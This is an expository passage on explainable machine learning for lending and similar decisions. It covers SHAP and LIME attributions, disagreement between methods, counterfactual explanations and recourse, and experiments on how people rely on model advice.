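Suppose a lender refuses an applicant only if she has a short credit history and also missed a payment. Half of all applicants have a short history, a tenth have missed a payment, and the two facts are independent. The rule's output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. For an applicant with both facts, the averages are:

| The applicant's facts filled in | Average output, v |
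|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Short history | 0.10 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 |

There are only two orders to average:

| Order | Short history adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Short history first | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Missed payment first | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| **Average** | **0.275** | **0.675** |

The attributions correctly add up to 0.95, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the average of 0.05. The rule needs both the missed payment and the short history, so removing either one would reverse the refusal. The missed payment has the larger attribution only because fewer people have one, but the applicant could easily conclude that it mattered more than twice as much as her short history.

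The numbers also change with the comparison population. If the lender compares her only with other people who have short histories, the missed payment gets 0.9 and the short history gets nothing, although a longer history would still get her the loan. An attribution measures how a person differs from some group. It isn't a causal effect, and it doesn't tell her what to change, as a counterfactual explanation would. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists misreadings from published research, such as the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by the amount of its attribution.

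When features are correlated, their attributions also depend on how v(S) is calculated. Suppose a model uses only criminal history, and a second feature always has the same value as criminal history. One method averages the model's output over people who share the defendant's values for the features in S. The unused feature then gets half the credit, because knowing it reveals the other. This method could likewise attribute part of a prediction to race in a model that never uses race, the same mistake that Rudin believes ProPublica made about COMPAS. The alternative is to keep the defendant's values for the features in S and take the remaining values from other people at random, which gives the unused feature no credit. But this can produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's output for them means little.

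### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods contradict each other. They trained a neural network on seven features describing 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate them high or low risk. They explained its outputs with LIME, SHAP and four methods that use gradients (the slope of the output at the defendant's own values). For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

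The methods usually disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 features, and on news articles. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both divided the picture into the same regions. Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal, in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked people how they settled such conflicts. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

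Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the slope is 0.034, so a gradient method gives almost no effect. A method that compares the output with the output at x = 0 gives an effect of 0.993. Both results are right, because x accounts for the high output but a small change in x would hardly alter it. Sarpong and Commey therefore count a disagreement as real only if the methods explain the same output, use the same features and comparison population, and have taken enough samples.

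Several explanation methods can all be correct and still give different lists of reasons for the same decision. A lender can then choose the list it finds most convenient, and an applicant who needs a reason won't know that the others exist. Researchers have also built models that discriminate even though their LIME and SHAP explanations show no sign of it.

An explanation can also be too vague to be wrong. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". The maps are nearly identical. They show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

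### Results that shift with small choices

The width of LIME's neighbourhood, σ, can determine whether a feature appears to matter. On the small lender's scorecard, an applicant gets 2 points for using over 60 percent of her available credit. Suppose LIME explains the score of someone who uses 72 percent. If σ is small, nearly all the copies that count are also above 60 percent, so credit use seems to have no effect. If σ is larger, copies below 60 percent count too, and credit use becomes one of the main reasons for the score, even though the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

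In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested the effect of a routine choice in preparing data. He trained a random forest on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then changed only the precision of the ages it was given. In one of the coarsest versions, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. Reducing the precision barely affected the forest's performance. The AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, and at most 5.8 percent of the 120 people he examined got a different prediction.

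The SHAP attributions for age moved much more. Patel first ran SHAP repeatedly on the original data to see how much the results varied by chance. Depending on the version, the age attribution then shifted by more than almost all of that chance variation for between 45 and 94 percent of people, although their predictions stayed the same. The three most important features rarely changed, but someone who compared the size of the age effect with that of another feature could have reached a different conclusion.

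Part of this shift is legitimate, because a man of 40 whom the forest treats as 29 should get a different attribution for age. The rounding affected LIME less, but LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from one run to the next. In four of the six versions, the rounding had no more effect than running LIME again. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, another 2026 paper, also found that SHAP's rankings in that comparison were generally more stable than LIME's.

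The quality of a LIME explanation is usually measured by how well the weighted sum fits the black box near the case. This measure did not reveal the problem, since its median stayed at about 0.54 in every version.

### What one explanation can establish

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) traces these failures to the complexity of the models rather than to inadequate explanation methods. It asks what someone can be certain of after receiving an explanation that the method computed perfectly and the lender reported honestly.

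Their definition works by elimination. A loan applicant starts with a class of models, F, that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees. Once she knows her own result, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, leaving F_explain. Now take a random sample, S, of other people. Each remaining model would give them some pattern of predictions. The explanation is informative if there is any chance that it rules out at least one pattern:

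Pr(patterns on S from F_explain ⊊ patterns on S from F_predict) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the first set is strictly smaller than the second. This is a low standard, because an explanation meets it by settling anything at all about a group of people who might really turn up. Günther and his co-authors prove that common explanations still fail it when the class of models is rich enough:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
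|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with a limit on their slope | Smooth functions whose slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| A counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | All of these classes |

The proof for gradients starts with any 1,000 people and any smooth model that gives the applicant her result. Someone could bend the model only within a region around her too small to include any of them. This can make the slope at her own case match any explanation without changing the model's predictions for the other 1,000, so the slope doesn't rule out any predictions for them.

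SHAP draws on much more of the model, so its failure is more surprising. When the program mixes values at random, the attributions depend on the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can put each of the 1,000 people in a leaf so narrow that it contains no such case. The model could then predict anything for those people without changing the applicant's attributions. A counterfactual gives the result for only one other case. An applicant may learn that $1,000 less debt would have brought approval, but the model could still refuse someone with $1,001 less. The nearest counterfactual is more useful because everyone closer to the applicant than that case must get the same result as she does. However, the programs in use search for a close case and don't guarantee that it is the closest.

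Assumptions about the model make explanations informative again because they rule out such local changes. Suppose the slope at the applicant's case is 2 and can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance. Then at a distance of 0.1, the output must differ from hers by between 0.195 and 0.205. A decision tree is limited by its number of leaves. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight, and once all of them are used to fit the predictions for other people, none are left for adjusting the attributions.

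The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help auditors who hope to understand a model by studying explanations of many cases.

The theorems cover only features that vary continuously, whereas many facts in a credit file are yes-or-no answers shared by thousands of people. Günther and his co-authors prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, provided that every cell contains people. The theorems also concern certainty rather than likelihood. A model trained on real loans is unlikely to contain a separate narrow leaf for every applicant, but an applicant can't rule it out. However, "informative" is a weak standard, and an explanation that meets it can still be useless to her.

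Günther and colleagues conclude that a lender should publish a fact about the model along with each explanation, such as the maximum depth of its trees or a limit on how fast its score can change. This is close to Rudin's position, because a model simple enough for trustworthy explanations may also be simple enough to read. But a neural network with a strict limit on how fast its output changes would still be a black box, even though its explanations could support some firm conclusions.

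### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Explanations can still be accurate in most cases, even if none of them proves much. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer proposed testing their accuracy by using them to predict a model's outputs. If an explanation describes how the model uses its features, it should be enough on its own to reconstruct those outputs.

To test SHAP, the program calculates its attributions for a sample of training cases. For each feature, it sorts the cases by that feature's value, divides them into 20 groups and averages the feature's attributions in each group, which gives a curve. To predict a new case, it reads one value from each curve and adds them up. It uses the outcomes only to set the overall level, so a good prediction has to come from the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer did the same with LIME, partial dependence profiles and accumulated local effects,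 a variant of partial dependence that avoids unrealistic combinations of features.

They scored each rebuilt predictor by its R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that it reproduced on held-out cases. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Over 13 datasets and four kinds of black box, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve lowered its score to −0.42, so SHAP's high score depends on what the explanations contain. LIME scored low partly because its estimated effects were consistently too small, and rescaling them raised its score to 0.76.

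The rebuilt predictors also predicted real outcomes well. Those based on SHAP had an average AUC of 0.895, almost the same as an additive model trained directly on the data and about 0.02 below the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer see this as a point against Rudin, because an organization could keep the black box's accuracy and still get explanations that convey nearly as much as an interpretable model would.

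This is good evidence that explanations can summarize a model's general behaviour, which fits Rudin's suggestion to call them "summaries of predictions". It is much weaker evidence that they can explain a single refusal. Averaging hundreds of explanations partly cancels out errors and individual differences, but an applicant receives only her own explanation. The curves also leave out any effect that depends on a combination of features. Such combinations are a likely source of the black box's extra accuracy, so the explanation would probably omit the part of the decision that justified using a black box.

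The rule with two facts shows how much a high score can hide. Averaging its SHAP attributions and adding them up gives these scores:

| Applicant | Rule's output | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|
| Short history and missed payment | 1 | 0.55 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0.45 |
| Short history only | 0 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.05 |

The rebuilt predictor ranks every refused applicant above every approved one, so its AUC is 1. But its R² is only 0.53, and its curves don't show that a refusal requires both facts.

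Correlated features may also do more harm than Selbæk and Hammer suggest. They estimate that at typical correlations, leaving the partial dependence curves unscaled lowers R² by 1 to 2 percent. But on their real datasets, rescaling them raised R² from 0.70 to 0.81. They also left out one dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one model. They acknowledge that their test can't show whether people understand an explanation or can use it to contest a decision.

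### A test procedure

A lender that keeps its black box should first test the fidelity of its explanations on applicants left out of training. It can rebuild the model's scores from the explanations and count how often they fall on the same side of the cut-off as the originals. The overall rate can hide a higher failure rate among refused applicants, who are most likely to need an explanation. Suppose the rebuilt scores match the black box's decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants, but 40 of the 50 mismatches are among the 200 it refused. The explanations then fail for 5 percent of all applicants and 20 percent of those refused.

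The choice of measure also matters. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six measures of quality scored the originals higher. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with average values and checks whether the output changes in line with their attributions. It scored the originals higher 98 percent of the time, and the rebuilding test did so 97 percent of the time. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. Shortness may make an explanation easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

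To test stability, the lender should first explain the same cases several times with different random samples, to measure how much the attributions vary by chance. It can then, as Patel did, change details that should not matter much, such as how it groups ages or which past applicants it uses for comparison, and see whether the attributions move by more than that. It should check separately whether the main reasons change, whether any effect changes direction and how much the effects change in size. If the sizes are unstable but the main reasons are not, the lender can report the reasons without numbers.

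Next, it should compare at least two methods under the conditions Sarpong and Commey set, so that all of them explain the same score against the same population. If they still give different main reasons for a refusal, a member of staff should examine the case before anyone sends an explanation. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods that treat correlated features as independent can make the same mistake.

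Finally, the lender should try the method on models whose workings it knows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten words to judge whether a product review was positive, and LIME found over 90 percent of those words. That is encouraging, but the models were simple, and the test did not check whether LIME got the sizes of the effects right. The lender's own scorecard is a stricter test because the correct points are printed on it, and its rule with two facts shows how a method handles combinations.

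For a test closer to the real system, the lender can train a copy of its black box on records with a planted flaw, such as a meaningless code that appears mostly on the files of people who defaulted. The lender can confirm that the copy relies on the code by changing it and checking that the score changes. If the explanations don't then rank the code among the main reasons, the lender has little basis for trusting the explanations of the real model.

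## Giving the affected person reasons and a way to change the outcome

Even an attribution that passes all of these tests may not show a refused applicant what would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation shows her this by describing a case much like hers that the model would approve. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one next time, without anyone having to understand how the model works.

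### Finding the nearest case with a different outcome

The program takes the trained model f and the applicant's features x, and looks for altered features x′ that minimize

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the altered case and her real one. The program raises λ until the altered case gets an output close enough to y′. It also repeats the search from several random starting values, which can lead to different counterfactuals.

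The choice of distance largely determines what the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, so half of all people lie within that distance of the median. If it is £8,000 for income and 1 for the number of loans, a £4,000 raise counts as 0.5 and paying off one loan counts as 1. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to confine the change to one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

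They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network predicted below-average grades for one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the program found that the student would need a grade average of 8.4 to get an average prediction, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the distance above, it kept the student's grade average the same and raised the exam score to 34.9.

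For two black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, which is evidence that the network used race. A counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that the network didn't use it, because the counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network and didn't change race.

The counterfactual method changes each feature as if the others would stay the same. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that few companies could build an accurate causal model or explain it to customers. They also expect people to use counterfactuals to check their records, and a clerical mistake can affect one entry without affecting the rest.

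### Searching only the changes a person can make

The nearest approved case is no help to an applicant if it is someone ten years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are open to change. Their program solves this problem:

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

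Here a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains only those available to someone with features x. Nobody can change their age, people can gain a degree but not lose one, and a developer may decide that nobody should have to marry to get a loan. One of the costs they propose is the largest shift in percentile:

cost(a; x) = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is v or lower. If 80 percent of applicants use no more than 72 percent of their credit, and 65 percent use no more than 60 percent, then lowering credit use from 72 to 60 percent counts as a change of 0.15.

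When a model's score is a weighted sum, standard software can find the easiest change that would reverse a decision, or prove that none exists, in under a tenth of a second. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove this, because it may miss a change that exists. With the proof, developers can check whether a model would leave anyone without recourse before they use it. Ustun and colleagues checked nine logistic regressions, trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers with different penalties for using features. A heavier penalty hardly affected accuracy, but it left some people with no recourse and raised the median difficulty score of the change the rest needed from 0.20 to 0.39.

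A shorter model can therefore give people less recourse than a longer one, because training may discard the features they could have changed. In an example from Ustun and colleagues, the obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, and they suggest asking about recent defaults instead. The small lender's card has a similar time limit, since its points for a missed payment expire after a year.

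The cost of recourse also depends on the training data. For another credit model, the median cost for young adults was 0.14 when the training data included people under 35 and 0.66 when the researchers left them out.

### Two ways to reverse one refusal

The applicant on the lender's card has 4 points, and the lender refuses anyone with 3 or more. Several things could change her total:

| Change | Points | Risk | Decision |
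|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | Refuse |
| She cuts her credit use to below 60% | 2 | 12% | Approve |
| She shows that the missed payment was a recording error | 1 | 5% | Approve |
| She does both | −1 | under 2% | Approve |
| She cuts her credit use but changes employer | 3 | 27% | Refuse |

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who owes $7,200 against a $10,000 credit limit, and she needs to pay off a little over $1,200 to qualify. Paying that amount is recourse, because she accepts the lender's facts and changes her situation before the next decision. If the lender also counted a missed payment against her, showing that she never missed one is contestation, because she argues that the lender relied on a false record and should reverse its decision.

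A counterfactual alone would not reveal the error. The program could correctly report that lower credit use would have brought approval, and she may then spend $1,200 to lower it when correcting her record would have solved the problem. A recourse program is even less likely to help, because it may treat past payments as unchangeable and leave them out.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts. If the bank told her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below some limit, she could calculate that hers was already below it and spot the mistake. But clerical errors are more or less random, so nobody can ensure that the counterfactual she receives involves the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote argue that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to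 show her the whole file, ask her to check it and run the model again.

Some counterfactuals do help a person challenge a model's output. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model rates a vegan at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so he has a good reason to think the model is wrong about him. He needs to know a fair amount of medicine to see this.

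Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, are more sceptical. Suppose an applicant with four loans and no other points learns that the lender refused him at 61 percent credit use but would have approved him at 60. He can fairly object that two people so similar should get the same answer. But the comparison shows only that the card is wrong about someone near the threshold, and the mistake could be approving people at 60 percent.

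They argue that a lender's own standards require it to reverse a decision if correcting a false entry changes the result or if new facts outweigh the ones the model used. A student accused of cheating, for example, could offer earlier drafts of her essay as new evidence. They also count disagreement among equally good models as evidence. Huang and Grote require less evidence, only enough to start a review. An odd counterfactual may justify a review even if it doesn't justify a reversal.

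### Choosing which counterfactual to show

A refusal usually has many valid counterfactual explanations, and the company chooses which one the applicant sees. Huang and Grote warn that the company may choose explanations that serve its own interests, which other philosophers call "explanation hacking". For example, an employer could tell a rejected candidate that another year of experience would have got him an interview, but not that being white would have too.

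Money could also influence the choice of explanation. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) discusses placing advertisements beside explanations, such as one telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python. A company that earned money from course providers would have a reason to recommend skills taught in paid courses.

Giving everyone every counterfactual isn't practical for a complicated model. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Finding this requires testing combinations of changes, and there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of ten doubtful yes-or-no features. Huang and Grote would instead let people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. They limit the number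 because unrestricted questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that companies worried about their intellectual property would allow much exploration.

An interpretable model largely removes this problem. The applicant can see that only two of the facts on her card could bring her below 3 points on their own, and she can test any combination by hand. The lender could still emphasize one of them in its letter, but she would see the other on her card.

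### When people follow the advice and still fail

A change in someone's life usually affects more than one feature. If the applicant takes a better-paid job to pay off her debt, she loses the point for staying with the same employer. Her total is then 3, and the lender refuses her again. She would not expect this if she had received only the advice about credit use, but the whole scorecard would let her see the problem and wait to change jobs until she had the loan. A readable model shows how each change affects the score, but not which changes cause others. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a causal approach that searches for the easiest effective actions instead of the nearest approved case. This requires a causal model, which Wachter and colleagues hoped to avoid.

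Advice may also improve the score without making repayment more likely. The applicant could get below 60 percent by persuading her card company to raise her limit from $10,000 to $12,500. She would then have 2 points but the same debt. Ustun and colleagues warn that a loan obtained this way could harm her if she then defaults.

Their own results include stranger advice. For a 28-year-old refused by a logistic regression, the listed changes included opening another line of credit, using slightly more of the available credit, and having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model was simple enough that a developer could have read it and noticed that it rewarded a late payment, but being readable did not stop it from learning that pattern.

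How hard a change is depends on the person, and the lender can't see most of what determines this. The percentile formula treats a shift of 15 points as equally hard for everyone, but finding $1,200 is easy for one applicant and impossible for another. Barocas and colleagues discuss offering people several options so that they can use what they know about their own lives. A card already provides those options, but it can't create one for an applicant who can only wait until her credit history is two years old.

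People also tend to assume that making a larger change than a counterfactual specifies will bring approval too, which isn't always true of a complex model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving people an interpretation that holds for the model in use. The assumption is safe for the lender's card, because less credit use never adds points. It may fail for an additive model with a jagged curve, but the applicant can check the curve.

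The model or the cut-off may change before a rejected applicant has acted on advice about how to be accepted. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a competition with two places, in which the organizers tell rejected candidates to reach a score of 0.51. In the next round, more than two people reach it, and one who followed the advice is rejected again. The paper proposes setting targets so that no more people can reach them than there are places, and guaranteeing for a stated period that those who do will be accepted.

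A readable model doesn't solve this problem either. If the lender lowers its cut-off from 3 points to 2 while the applicant is paying off her debt, her new total of 2 no longer qualifies. The lender could date the card and promise to honour it for six months. That promise costs the lender money if the economy worsens, but without it the card shows only what would have qualified her on the day she applied.

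### What people do with explanations

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment on explaining credit decisions, conducted for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders. The 8,860 adult participants judged five decisions about imaginary applicants and earned money for each correct answer. Two decisions were right. The other three were mistaken refusals: one used false data, one relied too heavily on a single feature, and one ignored a relevant feature. A simple decision tree made the decisions, and the researchers warned all participants that the algorithm could make mistakes.

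Each participant received one of four explanations at random. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. A second saw only the features the algorithm used and how each affected the result. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact rule.

| | All data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
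|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all five decisions, on average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Spotted false data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted an ignored feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging mistakes | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Nearly everyone caught the false data, whichever explanation they were given, because they could compare the applicant's true details with those the algorithm used. This supports showing people their files. Faults in the rule itself were much harder to find, and seeing the exact rule made people worse at finding them. Of the participants who saw only the data, 94 percent accepted the one correct refusal, so they were not simply readier to object.

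This finding counts against the argument that people can challenge a rule if they can read it. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made the faults harder to notice, or that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it was sound. The explanations had mixed effects on understanding. Between 83 and 85 percent of those who saw the features used could name the most important one, compared with 67 percent of those who saw only the data. But 34 percent of those who saw the exact rule could say what role the algorithm played in the decision, compared with 46 percent of the data-only group.

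The experiment's participants had no personal stake in the loans and no adviser. Every group received some explanation, so the results don't show whether any explanation was better than none. The experiment also counted a decision as mistaken if it disagreed with the researchers' prediction. One refusal counted as mistaken was based only on debt-collection accounts and not on the applicant's income of £180,000, but a reasonable person might have accepted that refusal. Despite these limits, a lender that publishes its card should put the applicant's full details beside it, including those the card doesn't use, and ask her what is missing.

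Other studies mostly record opinions. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants found explanations that told them what to do easier to act on than counterfactuals, and counterfactuals easier than typical examples. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* summarizes research in which people preferred personal plans to generic ones and were more willing to accept a decision if the recommended change seemed reasonable. That willingness could be a drawback when the decision is wrong. According to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), users of an interactive program called GAM Coach liked asking what-if questions, but counterintuitive plans sometimes confused them.

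A few experiments measure what people do, though only in simulations. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) had people apply for simulated loans and try to raise their credit level between applications. The median participant spent 27 minutes on the task and earned $4.30, so a refusal had small consequences.

Researchers have rarely measured outside the laboratory whether explanations lead people to correct errors, appeal or win approval. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) found no public data on real cases of recourse, and no bank that offers recourse the way research papers describe. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, partly so they can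 improve their applications or correct errors. But one standard reason is "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", with no indication of how many is too many. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told only "insufficient credit history" and can't check whether that is accurate. Credit bureaus offer simulators that show how a change would affect a person's score, although a better score doesn't guarantee a particular loan.

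A lender could run the missing experiment by sending half of its refused applicants, chosen at random, the usual list of reasons and the other half their scorecard and complete file. Over the next year, it would count how many people in each group corrected an error, appealed, or reapplied successfully. It would also need to track whether the new loans are repaid, because the advice has not helped people who get approved and then default.

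## Helping the human decision-maker judge the model's advice

Unlike the applicant, the loan officer who receives the score has to decide whether to follow it. In many systems the model only gives advice and a person makes the final decision, partly so that somebody is accountable for it. The officer should follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. She doesn't know in advance which it is, so she needs some sign, in the case or in the advice, that the model has made a mistake.

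### Agreement is a poor measure of judgment

Researchers measure the two ways of failing separately. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines them as fractions:

overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose two loan officers each handle 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
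| Follows right advice | 72 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Agrees with the model | 80 times | 97 times |
| Overreliance | 40% | 90% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 1% |
| **Correct decisions** | **84** | **81** |

An officer improves on the model only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she adds of her own. Officer A corrects 12 and adds 8, a net gain of four correct decisions. Officer B catches almost none of the model's errors, and her 81 correct decisions are only one more than the lender would get without her. A manager who looked only at how often each officer agrees with the model would wrongly conclude that Officer B makes better use of it.

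Even these fractions can mislead, because an officer who accepts the model's wrong advice to refuse an applicant might have refused anyway. Most researchers therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this method. Comparing the two answers gives two measures that are more exact. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. But asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice, so the results may not carry over to an office where the score is visible from the start.

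### What explanations add to the advice

The most complete summary of the experiments is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions and expresses each result as a standardized difference:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of accuracy

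Most of the benefit of advice with explanations seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations. Compared with no help, advice with explanations had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, the effect was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation were 11.5 percentage points, as in one recent experiment, these effects would be gains of about 6 points and 1 point.

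Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in studies at high risk of bias, which had problems such as poorly documented random assignment, but 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no help did not show this pattern. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation (0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals).

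Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average effect is near zero. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists who received explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 83.8 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for those who received only the AI's predictions. Both groups took about ten seconds per image. The radiologists with explanations followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1 percent, compared with 72.4 percent), but they were no better at catching its errors, overruling 50.8 percent of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent.

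### Clear models against opaque ones

Most of the studies Haag combined used post-hoc explanations, so we can't tell from them whether an interpretable model would help more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this directly in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

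All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of those facts or all eight. Some participants also saw its weights, while others saw it as a black box. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions once rounded, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. In the main part of the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two of the 12 apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

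People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow it significantly more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake. This also happened in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, and in the fourth.

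Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the clear model put people at a disadvantage by overloading them with information. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. When they went back to the first two experiments, they found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

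These results count against one argument for interpretable models in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues pointed out that a less accurate interpretable model could still lead to better decisions if doctors followed it more often. Participants here did not follow the clear model more often. However, they were members of the public estimating prices for a flat fee, and doctors may behave differently.

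*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) compared three kinds of support for deciding which patients to refer: a black box alone, a black box that also showed the importance of each feature, and a scorecard. People with any of the three were more accurate than people with none, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The scorecard was right in 71 percent of test cases and the black box in 77 percent, so the people who used the scorecard may have made up for its lower accuracy. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference.

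In the British experiment on credit decisions, too, people who saw the exact rule were the worst at finding its faults. None of these experiments gives a good reason to expect that a readable model will help people catch more errors when deciding individual cases. But researchers found the misleading asthma effect in the pneumonia data while reviewing a model, and a readable model seems more useful for that kind of review than for a quick check of a single prediction.

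### Persuasive explanations and divided advice

Language models can now write a fluent argument for any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments help. In the study, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three groups also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

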